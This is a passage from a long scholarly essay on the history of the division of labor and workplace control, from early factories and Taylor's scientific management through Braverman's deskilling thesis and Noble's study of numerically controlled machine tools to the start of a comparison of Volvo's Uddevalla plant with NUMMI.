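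Some of the evidence on costs goes against Williamson. Langlois reports a calculation by the economist Gregory Clark that the cost of holding half-finished goods would have been unimportant in the factories of the industrial revolution. Employers set up workshops when the material was especially valuable, such as Spanish wool, or when quality was a serious problem. Langlois notes that such workshops were few while putting-out was flourishing, so for most goods they must have saved less by reducing theft and poor work than putting-out saved through cheaper rural labor. Williamson's account also does little to explain why factories arose when they did, because merchants had always had to trust outworkers with their materials.

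The economist Kenneth Sokoloff estimated how output varied with firm size in early American manufacturing. In industries without mechanization, larger firms were generally more productive, up to about the size of a small factory. This suggests that factories could raise output even without machines. But people in larger shops may have worked harder, and unless the estimates account for that, they do not settle the argument with Marglin.

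### Workers who wanted to be made to work

Clark's *Factory Discipline* (1994) concluded that discipline succeeded mainly by getting more effort out of workers, rather than by providing the close coordination that new machines required. Clark agreed with Marglin on this, but thought that the workers gained as well. In his account, they disliked discipline but wanted the higher earnings and lacked the self-control to achieve them on their own, so they "effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder".

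Clark's key figure, quoted by Langlois, is that a worker under discipline earned 60 percent more a week than he could without it. Whether this was a good bargain depends on how much more he worked. If he put in 40 percent more effort, his pay per unit of effort rose by about 14 percent. If he put in 80 percent more, it fell by about 11 percent. A worker might reasonably accept even this lower rate if he needed the money.

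Langlois sets out the model behind this. The most an employer can afford to pay a worker is

w = ve − F

where e is the worker's effort, v is what each unit of effort is worth to the employer, and F is the cost of the equipment the worker occupies. In an invented example, effort is worth 1 penny a unit with cheap tools that cost 2 pence a day, and 2 pence a unit with a machine that costs 10 pence a day.

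| Units of effort per day | Most the employer can pay with cheap tools (pence) | Most the employer can pay with the costly machine (pence) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 |

The expensive machine is better for both sides, but only if the workers work hard. If effort drops from 12 units to 8, the employer loses 4 pence with the cheap tools and 8 pence with the machine, so he has more reason to insist on regular work when his equipment is expensive.

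Clark argues that paying more for each piece would not have replaced the foreman, even though yarn and cloth are easy to measure. He thinks workers offered a little more money for a little more effort would choose the time off, like the woman who stopped at four pounds of yarn. They would accept harder work only as part of a package with much higher pay. This explanation doesn't depend on any particular machine, so it can cover a handloom shed as well as a cotton mill. It also fits Bythell's finding that weavers in sheds earned more than weavers who did the same work at home.

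The weavers who stayed at home are harder to explain with Clark's theory. About 250,000 cotton weavers still worked at home well into the nineteenth century, for very low pay, and Marglin argued that new people must have kept entering the trade to maintain that number. A witness told a parliamentary committee in 1834 that a handloom weaver "can never submit" to factory discipline. If most workers had wanted a foreman, more of these weavers should have sought factory work. Perhaps the workers who minded discipline least went into factories, and Clark's theory describes them better than it describes those who stayed at home.

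Marglin also doubted that taking a factory job showed much about what people wanted. Mantoux described the first factory hands as disbanded soldiers, paupers and country people driven from their villages. Such people had to choose between the factory and starvation, with no cooperative workshop or well-paid trade at home open to them.

### Large markets and costly equipment

Langlois argues that none of these explanations is quite right, though he thinks Landes came closest. He starts from the growth of demand. A manufacturer who can count on selling large amounts of the same cloth can invest in equipment that would be wasteful for a small batch. Langlois compares this with printing, where a photocopier is enough for a few copies of a memo but a large, steady run justifies a press. Calico printers began to replace hand blocks with engraved cylinders in 1783, and jennies and water frames repeated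 the work of one spinning wheel on many spindles. Such equipment raised fixed costs, which made irregular work more expensive.

This explains the timing better than Williamson does, and it gives employers a reason for discipline related to output. It works less well for the handloom sheds, which used the same equipment as the cottagers. It might apply indirectly to Gott, whose steam-powered fulling machinery could run short of cloth if his hand weavers took Monday off.

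Langlois also disagrees with Clark about what supervisors did. Citing the historian Sidney Pollard, he says that outworkers often worked as hard as factory hands, but in bursts. Factories required people to work regularly and accurately and to look after machines they didn't own. Langlois suggests that supervision was partly a way to teach these skills. His example is the American South after the Civil War, where farm workers often began as closely supervised laborers and later became sharecroppers who ran their own work. If factory discipline had mainly been training, employers should have relaxed it once their workers had experience, but Langlois offers no evidence that factory employers did.

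However, he distinguishes working in one building from working under supervision. A merchant checked the finished yarn, while a factory owner or his foreman watched how people made it. Some employers brought workers together but still checked only the product. In late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century Lancashire, master spinners worked in a capitalist's mill, using his machines, power and cotton, and he paid them by the piece. The spinners ran the work themselves, hiring and disciplining their own helpers, many of them children.

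## Taylor's machine shop and Braverman's general theory

Some Lancashire mill owners gathered workers under one roof but left master spinners to run the work. The machine shop at the Midvale Steel Works in Philadelphia ran in much the same way when Frederick Winslow Taylor became a foreman there around 1880. The company set the piece rates, but the machinists decided how to cut the metal and how long each job took. Taylor spent the rest of his career trying to move those decisions to management. Braverman thought Taylor had stated openly what other managers practiced without admitting it, and he built a general theory of modern work on Taylor's writings.

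### The fight over pace at Midvale

Taylor came from a wealthy family but gave up his plans for Harvard and learned patternmaking and machining. He started as a laborer at Midvale, which friends of his parents owned, and within months he was in charge of the lathes. He later told a House committee that the machinists had agreed to limit output to about a third of what they could have done, which he knew because he had kept to the limit himself.

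The machinists had a good reason for holding back output. Suppose a man earns 25 cents a piece and makes ten pieces a day, for $2.50. He works harder, makes 15 and takes home $3.75. His employer thinks $2.50 is the right wage for a machinist, so he cuts the rate to 17 cents. The man now has to make 15 pieces to earn $2.55. During the dispute, Taylor admitted to the machinists that he would also have held back in their place.

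The fight lasted two or three years. Taylor got on a lathe to show one of the men that the man could produce more, then laid him off when his output stayed the same. The replacement joined the others. Taylor next chose some intelligent laborers who had never had the chance to learn a trade, and taught them to run a lathe in exchange for a promise to do a fair day's work. After learning, every one of them kept to the machinists' pace. Taylor halved their piece rate, so that they could earn a decent wage only by working faster, and they eventually gave in. Machinists then began breaking parts of their machines to prove that he was overloading the machines. He fined the men for every breakage, whoever was at fault, and paid the money into the workers' benefit fund.

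Taylor had expected the laborers to side with him because he had taught them their trade. But they worked beside the machinists, who put heavy pressure on them outside the plant. He later made it a rule to deal with workers one at a time.

This is Taylor's own account, given about 25 years after he won the dispute, though much of it does him little credit. It also suggests another way to end the dispute. If the men held back because they feared a rate cut, a promise not to cut the rate might have raised output without taking any decisions away from them. But it would have been hard to get anyone to believe the promise. Taylor himself later complained that employers cut his incentive rates like any others as soon as the labor market let them.

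### Twelve variables on a lathe

Taylor concluded that he had struggled because management did not know how much work a man could do in a day. He thought his men together knew ten times as much as he did. One remedy was time study, in which an observer times the separate motions of a job and uses the results to set a standard for the whole job. Another was the metal-cutting experiments he began in 1880 and continued for 26 years.

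A machinist turning steel had to choose the speed of the lathe, the depth of the cut, the shape of the tool and much else. Taylor counted twelve variables, which would give about 244 million combinations if each had only five possible settings. He ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests and cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He put the results into a special slide rule that gave the best combination for a job, and machinists had to follow instructions based on the slide rule.

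Taylor set up a planning room to prepare these instructions. Its staff worked out each man's task at least a day ahead, and in most cases he received a card with written instructions on what to do, how to do it and how much time to take. Taylor also divided supervision among several foremen with different functions. When owners worried about the cost of the planners, he replied that highly paid mechanics were already doing nearly all of the planners' work and were poorly trained for the clerical part. But he warned that the planners must have enough work to keep them from standing idle.

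Some of the gain was technological efficiency in the strict sense. Nobody had known the best settings before the tests, and a lathe with better settings cuts more metal in an hour without any extra effort from the machinist.

It does not explain why the machinists couldn't have used the slide rule themselves. Taylor argued that a man could not work at a machine and a desk at the same time, that workers had neither time nor money for experiments, and that a worker who found a faster method would keep it secret. The workers' lack of money is a good reason for the company to pay for the research, but not to keep the results from them. In *Shop Management* (1903), Taylor gave a reason based on wages rather than science, writing that his system would reach its full possibilities only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments", who would therefore be cheaper, ran almost all the machines.

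### The pig-iron story

Taylor's best-known example was work done by hand. At the Bethlehem Steel Company, a gang of about 75 men loaded pig iron onto railroad cars. Each man picked up a 92-pound bar, carried it up a plank and dropped it in the car. The men averaged 12½ long tons a day each, and Taylor calculated that a first-class man should load 47 or 48.

In Taylor's account, he had the gang watched for several days and picked a thrifty man whom he called Schmidt. He offered Schmidt $1.85 a day, instead of the usual $1.15, if he did exactly as he was told. A supervisor with a watch told Schmidt when to lift, walk and rest, and by half past five he had loaded 47½ long tons (of 2,240 pounds each). That is about 1,157 bars, or one every 31 seconds through a ten-hour day. At the old pace, a man carried one about every two minutes. Schmidt's pay rose 61 percent, while the labor cost of a ton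 fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9.

Many readers doubted the tonnage figures, and Taylor (1911) added a footnote to *Principles of Scientific Management* defending them. Even if the figures are right, they mostly show that Schmidt worked harder. Taylor conceded that only one man in eight in the gang was strong enough for the task, so he was also comparing an average worker with a specially chosen one.

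In *Taylor's Pig Tale* (1974), Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared the story with a June 1899 report by two of the men who ran the trial, James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle. They concluded that Taylor had largely invented the published version. Schmidt was based on a real laborer, Henry Noll. The company was moving the loaders to a piece rate of 3.75 cents a ton, so a man had to load nearly 31 tons to earn his old $1.15 a day. Doubling his output to 25 tons would have earned him 94 cents. These terms were much harsher than those in the book, where a man who obeys gets a 60 percent raise.

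Braverman used Taylor's version because it illustrated the theory clearly, and he regarded most of Taylor's "experiments" as exaggerated demonstrations. The story is still good evidence of what Taylor wanted managers to do, but not of how well his system worked.

### Three principles

Braverman drew three principles from Taylor's writings. First, management collects the knowledge that workers have built up in their trades and turns it into rules and formulas. Second, it moves all planning out of the shop, which Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. Third, it uses its monopoly of this knowledge to prescribe each step of the work and the time allowed for it. The instruction card was one way of doing this, but Schmidt had no card and took his instructions from a man with a watch.

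The lathe experiments only partly fit the first principle, because much of the knowledge they produced was new. But the principles work together. A manager who doesn't know how long a job takes has to accept the workers' word, and a worker who understands the whole job can find reasons to depart from the plan.

Braverman combined this with the Babbage principle. Once planners have made the difficult decisions, the employer can hire cheaper people for what remains. He quoted the economist John Commons's description of a slaughterhouse, where work on the hide alone had nine positions at eight rates of pay. A 20-cent man pulled off the tail, while 40-cent and 50-cent men used their knives on different parts. Braverman thought this pattern was the general law of the capitalist division of labor, and that it produced a few people whose time was extremely valuable and a great many whose time was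 worth almost nothing.

The arrangement also added costs, because every operation on the shop floor now needed somebody in the office to design it, schedule it, check it and record the result. Braverman described this as a replica of production on paper. It gave managers records they could inspect without going to the shop floor, and Taylor believed that it paid for itself.

### Clerks, cooks and checkout workers

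In 1832, Babbage described a precedent for dividing mental work. During the French Revolution, an official named Prony had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned these into numbers and devised checks. Between 60 and 80 others only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, yet Babbage reported that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. Prony also set up two separate workshops to verify each other's results.

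Braverman thought the same thing had happened in twentieth-century offices. Clerks sorted letters into standard types and answered them with prepared paragraphs, leaving the unusual ones to a better-paid correspondent. Managers could then compare the number of letters in each batch with the time spent on them. In 1963, three specialists in office work calculated that an operator should punch a typical data card in just under 14 seconds. They allowed an extra twenty-eighth of a second of "mental time" for each letter of the alphabet. Companies were also replacing personal secretaries with typing centers and with support staff who each served four to eight managers.

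His evidence for service work was similar. He reported that the Stouffer's restaurant chain had told an applicant that it needed "thawer-outers", not cooks. Supermarkets were planning to install optical scanners, and he expected new checkout clerks to reach full speed within a few hours because they would not need to learn the prices.

Much of this comes from handbooks and trade magazines, which describe what managers hoped to achieve. A table that allows 14 seconds for a card doesn't prove that anyone kept up that pace all day. Taylor's laborers had agreed to a plan for their work but ignored it until he halved their pay.

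### Workers' responses and other forms of control

Many critics have complained that Braverman described management's plans and neglected the workers' response. In *Braverman and Class Composition*, written about fifty years after his book, Woodcock, Briley and colleagues (2026) accept that he left this part undeveloped. He described workers' hostility as a "subterranean stream" that surfaces when conditions permit, but he did not pursue the idea, and he died two years after the book appeared. Woodcock and colleagues want to restore his work to its original political purpose by studying how workers organize within a given labor process. Three writers of the late 1970s had already looked more closely at what happened between managers and workers.

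In *Industry and Labour* (1977), the economist Andrew Friedman argued that managers could choose between direct control, which was Taylor's method, and "responsible autonomy", which meant giving workers some freedom and status in the hope that they would use it for the firm's benefit. His main example was the Coventry car industry. After the Second World War, the Standard Motor Company paid large gangs a collective bonus and let them decide among themselves how to divide much of the work. The unions were strong and labor was scarce, so close supervision would have been expensive. Managers could still use direct control on workers who were easier to replace.

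Richard Edwards, another economist, distinguished three kinds of control in *Contested Terrain* (1979). Under simple control, an owner or foreman gives orders in person, as in a small nineteenth-century firm. Under technical control, machinery sets the pace, as on Ford's assembly line. Under bureaucratic control, employers rely largely on written rules, such as the job descriptions, pay grades and promotion procedures at his example, the camera company Polaroid. Edwards thought employers changed methods when the old ones caused trouble. An assembly line disciplines each worker, but it also connects their work, so a small group can stop the whole plant.

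The sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job as a machine operator in an engine plant near Chicago in 1974 and described it in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The operators treated piecework as a game they called making out. They tried to beat the quota by enough to earn a bonus, using their own shortcuts and trading favors with the men who brought the materials and set up the machines. But they did not report more than about 140 percent of the quota, because they feared management would raise it. Burawoy argued that by playing the game, workers came to accept its rules, so the company got their cooperation without constant orders.

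Nearly a century after Taylor worked at Midvale, these operators were still limiting their output for the same reason as the workers there, and they still knew things about their jobs that the time-study department didn't. Even when a company has taken over the knowledge of a trade, the people left with smaller jobs soon learn things about those jobs by doing them every day.

These cases show that Braverman was wrong if he thought Taylor's method was the only effective way to control work. They are weaker evidence against his claim about the division of tasks, because the Chicago operators had some freedom but used it within narrow jobs that other people had designed. Studies of a few firms also cannot show how common each method was.

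Academics may also have paid too much attention to control. Woodcock and colleagues cite Sheila Cohen's argument that workers often care more about their pay and how hard they have to work than about control. That fits Midvale, where the machinists were defending a piece rate.

### Skill in American manufacturing

According to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman himself called it too simple to say that capitalism steadily makes every job simpler, though readers often reduce the book to that claim. He recognized that new industries gave some people better jobs than they had before, and that factories needed more planners and engineers. But he thought these openings masked a long decline in the skill of the working class as a whole. Historical data can test parts of that claim.

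*De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2024) provides the most detailed test, using the US Department of Labor's 1899 Hand and Machine Labor study. Government agents chose hundreds of precisely defined products, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes. For each product they recorded every operation, who did it and how long it took, first in a modern factory and then in a shop that used old hand methods. They also matched the operations, so researchers can compare the same step under both systems.

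After leaving out unsuitable cases, Atack and colleagues had 550 products. They sorted the workers' occupations into white-collar workers, skilled artisans, semi-skilled operatives and common laborers. They counted an operation as deskilled if the last two groups did a larger share of it in the factory than in the hand shop. By this measure, almost 36 percent of operations were deskilled.

Powered machinery is the obvious explanation, but owners decided where to install it. If they put machines where they already planned to use cheap labor, a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of the machines. To avoid this problem, Atack and colleagues used the verbs in the descriptions of the hand work to predict which operations would use power. They could do this because engineers in the 1890s knew how to apply power to some activities and not to others, whatever an individual owner preferred.

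With this method, they found that mechanization explained about 16 percent of the deskilling. Since 55 percent of the factory operations used power, this implies that powering an operation raised its chance of deskilling by roughly ten percentage points. In an earlier version of the paper, Atack and colleagues put the share at 7 to 15 percent. In both versions, they attributed more of the deskilling to the division of labor, which they measured in the published paper by the share of tasks that an average worker performed.

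This supports Braverman's view that the organization of work mattered more than the machines, but it doesn't show why owners organized work that way. Atack and colleagues point out that better transport gave factories larger markets, which encouraged them to divide their work. This is close to Smith's explanation. The verb-based method also deals only with the choice to use power, so the figure for the division of labor is safer to read as an association than as a proven cause.

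The same records are evidence against the strong thesis that dividing tasks brought no gain in output. On average, a factory operation took 17 percent of the time it took by hand. In an earlier study, Atack and colleagues could attribute only a quarter to a third of this advantage directly to powered machinery. About half of the factory operations used no power but were still faster than hand work, and much of that gain was linked to the finer division of labor.

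However, the agents did not measure how hard people worked. They also compared the most advanced factories with the most primitive shops. For about three-quarters of the products, they had to rely on accounts from people who had once done the hand work, in one case about work from as early as 1813. Even so, if the division of labor had contributed nothing, faster work and poor memories would have to explain a very large difference.

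The wider trend in occupations fits Braverman's theory less well. In *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* (2014), Lawrence Katz and Robert Margo report that the share of skilled manual workers in manufacturing fell by 17 percentage points between 1850 and 1910, while the share of operatives and laborers rose by seven. White-collar work also grew, so they describe manufacturing as "hollowed out" rather than simply deskilled. This resembles the split between planners and detail workers that Braverman predicted, but the upper group was much larger than the "relatively few" he expected.

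In the economy as a whole, they found no deskilling over the same period. As a share of all jobs, low-skill jobs fell, middle-skill jobs held steady and high-skill jobs grew. This shift toward higher-skill jobs continued through much of the twentieth century.

Braverman could reply that job titles are a poor guide to skill. Office work counts as white-collar work even if it consists of punching cards, and he thought the standard for calling work skilled had fallen. He also regarded farming as the most widespread of all crafts, so he would not have seen a move from the farm to the factory or the office as a clear gain. These objections are fair, and they also apply to Atack and colleagues, who measured skill by occupation. But they make Braverman's general claim harder to test. The evidence for deskilling is good for particular jobs in nineteenth-century manufacturing and much weaker for the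 working population as a whole.

### The loss of people who understood the whole job

Braverman wrote mostly about what workers lost, but he noticed one serious problem for management. In an office where each clerk knows only one step, few people can deal with an error or a special case. He thought such an office "functions badly" outside its routine. Managers had divided the work partly because they feared depending on a few experienced clerks, but they then depended on the even smaller number of people who still understood the system.

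How much harm a worker's ignorance does depends on the work. In Prony's workshops it did no apparent harm, because every sum was of the same simple kind, the people above had devised the checks, and another workshop repeated the whole calculation. Ignorance can do harm when the plan does not cover a case, such as an insurance claim with a missing document or a steel bar with a hard spot in it, because the person who comes across it may not know enough to see that something is wrong.

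Management could also lose improvements. James Watt was an instrument maker by trade, and Samuel Crompton, who invented the spinning mule, was a spinner. Taylor's associate Frank Gilbreth spent years studying more efficient methods of laying bricks, and Taylor had no doubt that bricklayers had thought of all of them many times in the past 4,000 years. He didn't expect them to share such ideas with an employer, so he wanted management to do the research. Engineers did replace much of what the crafts had contributed. Braverman gives no figures for uncaught errors or missed ideas, so it is impossible to say whether companies lost more than they gained.

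The loss of skill can also become self-perpetuating. Braverman quotes a food writer who reported that restaurants blamed their use of frozen meals on a shortage of skilled cooks. But kitchens paid some of the lowest wages in any industry, and a restaurant that only thaws food trains no cooks. If it later tries to return to fresh cooking, it may not find anyone who knows how to do it.

Supervision weakens in a similar way. When the Midvale machinists broke their lathes and falsely blamed the speed, Taylor could challenge them because he had learned the trade and run a lathe himself. Braverman observed that in later factories, lower-level supervisors often understood the process little better than the workers did. A foreman who knows only the instruction card can check that a man is following it but can't easily spot a mistake in the card itself.

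## Machine tools programmed away from the shop floor

Taylor's instruction cards listed the settings for a job, but a machinist still had to work the lathe by hand. After 1945, engineers developed two ways to make a lathe or a milling machine run automatically. With record-playback, the machine repeated movements it had recorded while a machinist made the first part. With numerical control, it followed a program written in an office. American manufacturers adopted numerical control and almost entirely abandoned record-playback.

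In *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), the historian David Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it moved decisions off the shop floor. He expanded the argument in *Forces of Production* (2011, first published 1984). If he was right, managers rejected a workable alternative partly for the sake of control. Marglin and Braverman mostly lacked evidence of this kind.

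### Two ways to make a tape

A machine tool cuts metal away from a block until only the finished part is left. Factories mostly use these machines for small batches, so an automatic one has to switch easily from one part to another. Both methods used a tape, so switching to a new part required only a new tape.

Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee demonstrated record-playback at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, in 1947. A machinist was meant to make one part in the usual way while the machine recorded its movements on magnetic tape, although the engineers did the machining themselves in the demonstrations. For a complicated curve, the machine could follow a stylus as it moved along a template. The tape then drove the machine through the same movements, to within a thousandth of an inch. The recording included adjustments that a machinist made without thinking, such as those for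 wear.

Numerical control began with John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan. He sold the idea to the Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952. The programmer starts from the blueprint, describes the part mathematically and works out the path of the cutting tool. He then breaks the path into short straight lines and codes them as numbers on punched tape. To keep a circle with a 4-inch radius accurate to a thousandth of an inch, he needs about 140 lines. He also has to foresee everything that will happen at the machine, because in theory nobody there will make any decisions.

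Noble compared record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance, and numerical control to the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards. Record-playback left the knowledge of how to cut a part with the machinist, so the company needed him again whenever the design changed. Numerical control was supposed to move that knowledge to the programmer, taking Taylor's separation of conception from execution a step further.

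But record-playback, Noble's alternative, would also have divided the work, though differently. Holmes's boss, Harry Palmer, called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", because one of them could make the tape and lower-paid workers could load the machine afterward. The few who made tapes would have kept their skill and some bargaining power, but many others would have become unnecessary.

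### The cost of programming

A shop with record-playback needed a skilled machinist and sometimes a template, but no computer or programmers. It lost the use of a production machine during the recording. In a paper on one large milling machine, engineers from GE and the toolmaker Giddings and Lewis predicted that record-playback would cost "only a fraction" of the machine's purchase price.

Numerical control was expensive to run because programs took so long to write, sometimes weeks for a complex part. An MIT study found that for some jobs, the cost of programming by hand canceled out the savings from the machine. MIT's solution was APT, a programming language that the Air Force paid for. APT needed the largest computers available, and at first all its programmers were professional mathematicians.

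Aircraft companies could afford this because the Air Force covered their costs. According to Noble, many other users went bankrupt after believing salesmen. He also thought it was very hard to tell whether the machines paid for themselves, since firms rarely checked later whether the forecasts used to justify a purchase had been right.

### What the engineers told Noble

Noble interviewed several of the GE engineers about 30 years after the demonstrations. Earl Troup, whose group linked the company's researchers with its sales staff, told him that record-playback left speeds, cuts and output to the machinist. Troup said numerical control gave these decisions to management, and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" Another engineer, Orrin Livingston, said that managers liked being able to write down what they wanted without getting their hands dirty or arguing.

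These statements are frank, but they are decades-old memories of what customers wanted, from people who were trying to sell the equipment. The engineers also remembered a visitor from a machine tool company who said he wanted a machine that would "do what I say, not what I do". Noble took this partly as a wish to stop depending on workers, but he acknowledged that it also had a technical meaning, since a recording could only reproduce what a machinist could already do.

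Noble also stressed the labor conflict at GE. A strike had closed all the company's plants in early 1946, and Holmes and Peaslee began their project later that year without telling the union. However, the project produced record-playback. The strike may help explain why GE wanted automatic machines, but it doesn't explain why its customers preferred one kind over the other.

Noble's evidence is better on how companies used numerical control once they had it. He asked two managers at a Connecticut plant why operators didn't write their own programs, since many of the programs were simple. The managers first said operators wouldn't know how to set the speeds. Noble pointed out that the same people probably set them on ordinary machines. The managers then said operators couldn't understand the programming language, and he replied that operators could often be seen reading the tapes to find out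 what was coming. Finally, one of the managers admitted they didn't want operators to write the programs.

### Air Force money and five-axis parts

Noble conceded that record-playback could not make some of the parts the Air Force wanted. An ordinary milling machine moves the cutter along three axes: left and right, forward and back, up and down. A five-axis machine also tilts the tool or the part in two directions, and a machinist can't coordinate all five movements by hand.

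Templates could have removed part of this limitation. In 1951, Lockheed asked for a five-axis machine to cut aircraft skins, and Giddings and Lewis won the contract with a record-playback system that would have recorded its movements from templates. The company switched to computer-made tapes before regular production began, so nobody found out how well the original plan would have worked.

Complex aircraft parts were also a small share of all metalworking. Noble thought that machinists could handle more than 90 percent of jobs. David Gossard, an engineer who developed a simpler programming method in the late 1960s, estimated that 80 percent of numerical control work outside aerospace needed continuous movement along at most two axes, plus a third axis that the program could set. The need for five-axis parts can explain what the Air Force bought, but not why ordinary shops had so little choice.

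Air Force spending, which came to at least $62 million between 1949 and 1959, explains much of the rest. Until 1953, Giddings and Lewis was the only company interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955 the Air Force changed its plans for buying machine tools and ordered 105 numerically controlled machines, including 42 conversions of older ones. It put them in its contractors' factories and paid the contractors to learn to use them. Machine tool companies could now sell expensive equipment without worrying much about what a small shop could afford. *Programmable Automation Industries*, a chapter in a 1984 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, also credits government programs to improve military procurement with helping to launch the industry.

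A comparison with Britain supports this explanation. Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects from the mid-1950s to develop automatic controls for machine tools. All four failed because the market their developers expected did not appear. British employers presumably wanted control over their machinists too, but that was not enough to make them buy the machines.

The Air Force and MIT had motives for backing numerical control that did not depend on a dispute with machinists. The Air Force did want control, but mainly over production between factories. It wanted to send the same program to any contractor so that it could move work quickly in a war. Thomas Edwards, an engineer who monitored the MIT project for the Air Force, argued in 1951 that record-playback would be much cheaper for machine tools. His colleague Joseph Columbro later told Noble that senior officers thought they had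 already invested too much in numerical control to try something else. MIT's engineers were also committed to digital computers.

GE failed to sell record-playback in 1947 and 1948, before the Air Force backed its rival, so subsidies can't explain that failure. The prototype had technical problems. It contained about 200 electronic tubes, and the engineers had trouble stopping and restarting a recording. It copied any errors in the template and introduced more during recording and playback. Some visitors asked why they should record a template when a machine could trace it each time. GE also dealt only with machine builders, so small shops that might have wanted the system never heard of it.

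Noble replied that the early numerical control machines also had serious faults, which the Air Force paid to fix. His point is fair, and it means that the failure of the GE prototype is little evidence of how good record-playback could have become. It also makes control over workers less necessary as an explanation, because unequal funding could have produced the same result.

### Operators who still had to intervene

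Numerically controlled machines still needed skilled operators. Noble found that operators had to step in repeatedly to allow for worn tools and rough castings, and to correct mistakes in the program. Many companies first put unskilled people on the machines but soon changed their minds, partly because a crash could wreck very expensive equipment.

Managers had also hoped to set pay rates from the running time of the tape and to stop workers from limiting their output. But operators needed a dial to adjust the cutting speed, and in many shops they kept it at 70 or 80 percent of the programmed rate. Noble reports that some managers responded by writing programs that ran at 130 percent of the rate they wanted. With the dial at 70 or 80 percent, the machine then ran at 91 or 104 percent of that rate. Other managers locked the dials, but then the operators couldn't make the corrections that good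 parts required.

By the late 1970s, newer machines had small computers that let operators edit programs at the machine. Noble compared two plants that used the same types of machines to make similar products: a GE plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned plant in Kongsberg, Norway. At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, and management often locked the controls. If a program failed during a night shift, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg, operators learned programming and routinely changed the order of operations or rewrote parts of a program. A programmer then approved the corrected version before it went into the library.

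The comparison shows that the machine did not determine who controlled the program. Kongsberg had an unusually strong union, which had hired its own computer researchers and won a say in decisions about technology. Noble notes that the plant was exceptional even in Norway. He gives no output figures for the two plants, so the comparison can't show which was more productive.

### Surveys of who wrote the programs

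The early surveys mostly supported Noble. The sociologist Earl Lundgren, who studied larger American shops in the late 1960s, reported a dramatic shift of planning and control from the shop floor to the office. In Britain in 1968, Erik Christenson found that machinists kept control of the whole process, and their old pay scale, only where the machines used record-playback or another form of manual programming. But he found just six record-playback machines, too few to show how the method would have worked if widely used.

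In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, Maryellen Kelley later studied US plants of various sizes that used machines with microprocessors. She tested whether managers would take over programming, as Taylor would have wanted, or whether the new technology would give workers control of it. Neither prediction described the general trend well, because white-collar and blue-collar workers shared control. In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*, Kelley (1990) then asked what distinguished the workplaces that let blue-collar workers write programs.

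Noble's choice of industry may also have made numerical control look more damaging to skill than it usually was. The Society for the History of Technology's memorial essay, *David Noble*, describes the reception of his book as "distinctly polarized". In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, B. Kuttner, the president of a tooling company in Michigan, agreed that aerospace companies separated programming from cutting metal. But he wrote that they had fewer than 10 percent of the installed machines, and that in small shops numerical control did the opposite of deskilling. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, praised the history but also objected to Noble's account of skill, and doubted that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers. Kuttner had a business interest in the technology, but his point about small shops is consistent with Kelley's finding of shared control.

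### The cheaper method that Ford dropped

The most direct evidence on efficiency comes from Ford's tool and die shop in Dearborn, Michigan. In the late 1960s, a supervisor named Ralph Kuhn thought the company's programming language was too slow and expensive. He spent a few hours teaching a simpler method to two machinists who had never programmed before. The machinists then programmed three typical parts, and the programming office programmed the same parts on its computer. According to Noble, the machinists' method took a quarter of the time and cost 20 percent as much.

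This saving mattered because Ford often made a tape to produce just one part. Suppose a program costs $500 when the office writes it and $100 when machinists write it, and machining costs $50 a part. A single part then costs $550 with the office program and $150 with the machinists' program. In a batch of 100, each part costs $55 or $51, so a manager could keep the programming in the office for little extra per part.

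For a year and a half, machinists at Dearborn programmed all the simpler, straight-cut milling with Kuhn's method. As contract talks approached, the United Auto Workers insisted that its members keep the programming work. Ford refused and eventually ordered Kuhn to go back to the office method. In 1972 he tried a form of record-playback, tracing a model of a part to make the tape. He made the tape for a window regulator in ten minutes, a job that might have taken days with the office method, but Ford dropped this idea too.

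At Dearborn, managers apparently chose the more expensive method to keep control. That supports the weak thesis that control is sometimes the deciding reason for dividing work. The evidence is limited because the trial covered only three parts and the story comes mainly from Kuhn, who was still frustrated about it years later. He also blamed staff engineers who had spent heavily on their own language and didn't want to admit a mistake.

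But Kuhn's first method was itself a form of numerical control, so Ford was choosing who would program machines it already owned. The earlier choice of numerical control over record-playback is harder to explain as a way to control workers. For five-axis parts, numerical control could do things that record-playback had not been shown to do. For ordinary parts, record-playback may well have been cheaper, but nobody developed it far enough to find out, much as nobody knows what Arkwright's small spinning frames could have earned in cottages.

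## Building whole cars at Uddevalla and dividing the work at NUMMI

Unlike record-playback, Volvo's alternative to the assembly line had a full-scale trial. At Uddevalla, on the west coast of Sweden, small teams assembled whole cars from 1989 until Volvo closed the plant in 1993. During the same years, Toyota and General Motors (GM) jointly ran NUMMI (New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc.), a plant in Fremont, California, where each worker repeated a job that took about a minute.

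Adler and Cole (1993) argued in *Designed for Learning* that NUMMI had the better system. The Swedish researcher Christian Berggren replied in *Point/Counterpoint* (1994). Sandberg's *Enriching Production* (1995) reprinted Adler and Cole's article with their postscript responding to Berggren, and included a chapter by Berggren and other studies of Uddevalla.

### Long jobs and short jobs

Volvo began planning the Uddevalla plant in 1985, when Swedish unemployment was very low and assembly-line workers were hard to find. The first plan was for about 700 workers doing two-minute tasks. Volvo's chief executive, Pehr Gyllenhammar, wanted better jobs, and so did the metalworkers' union, which took part in the design. The final plan had 48 teams working in parallel, each building complete cars.

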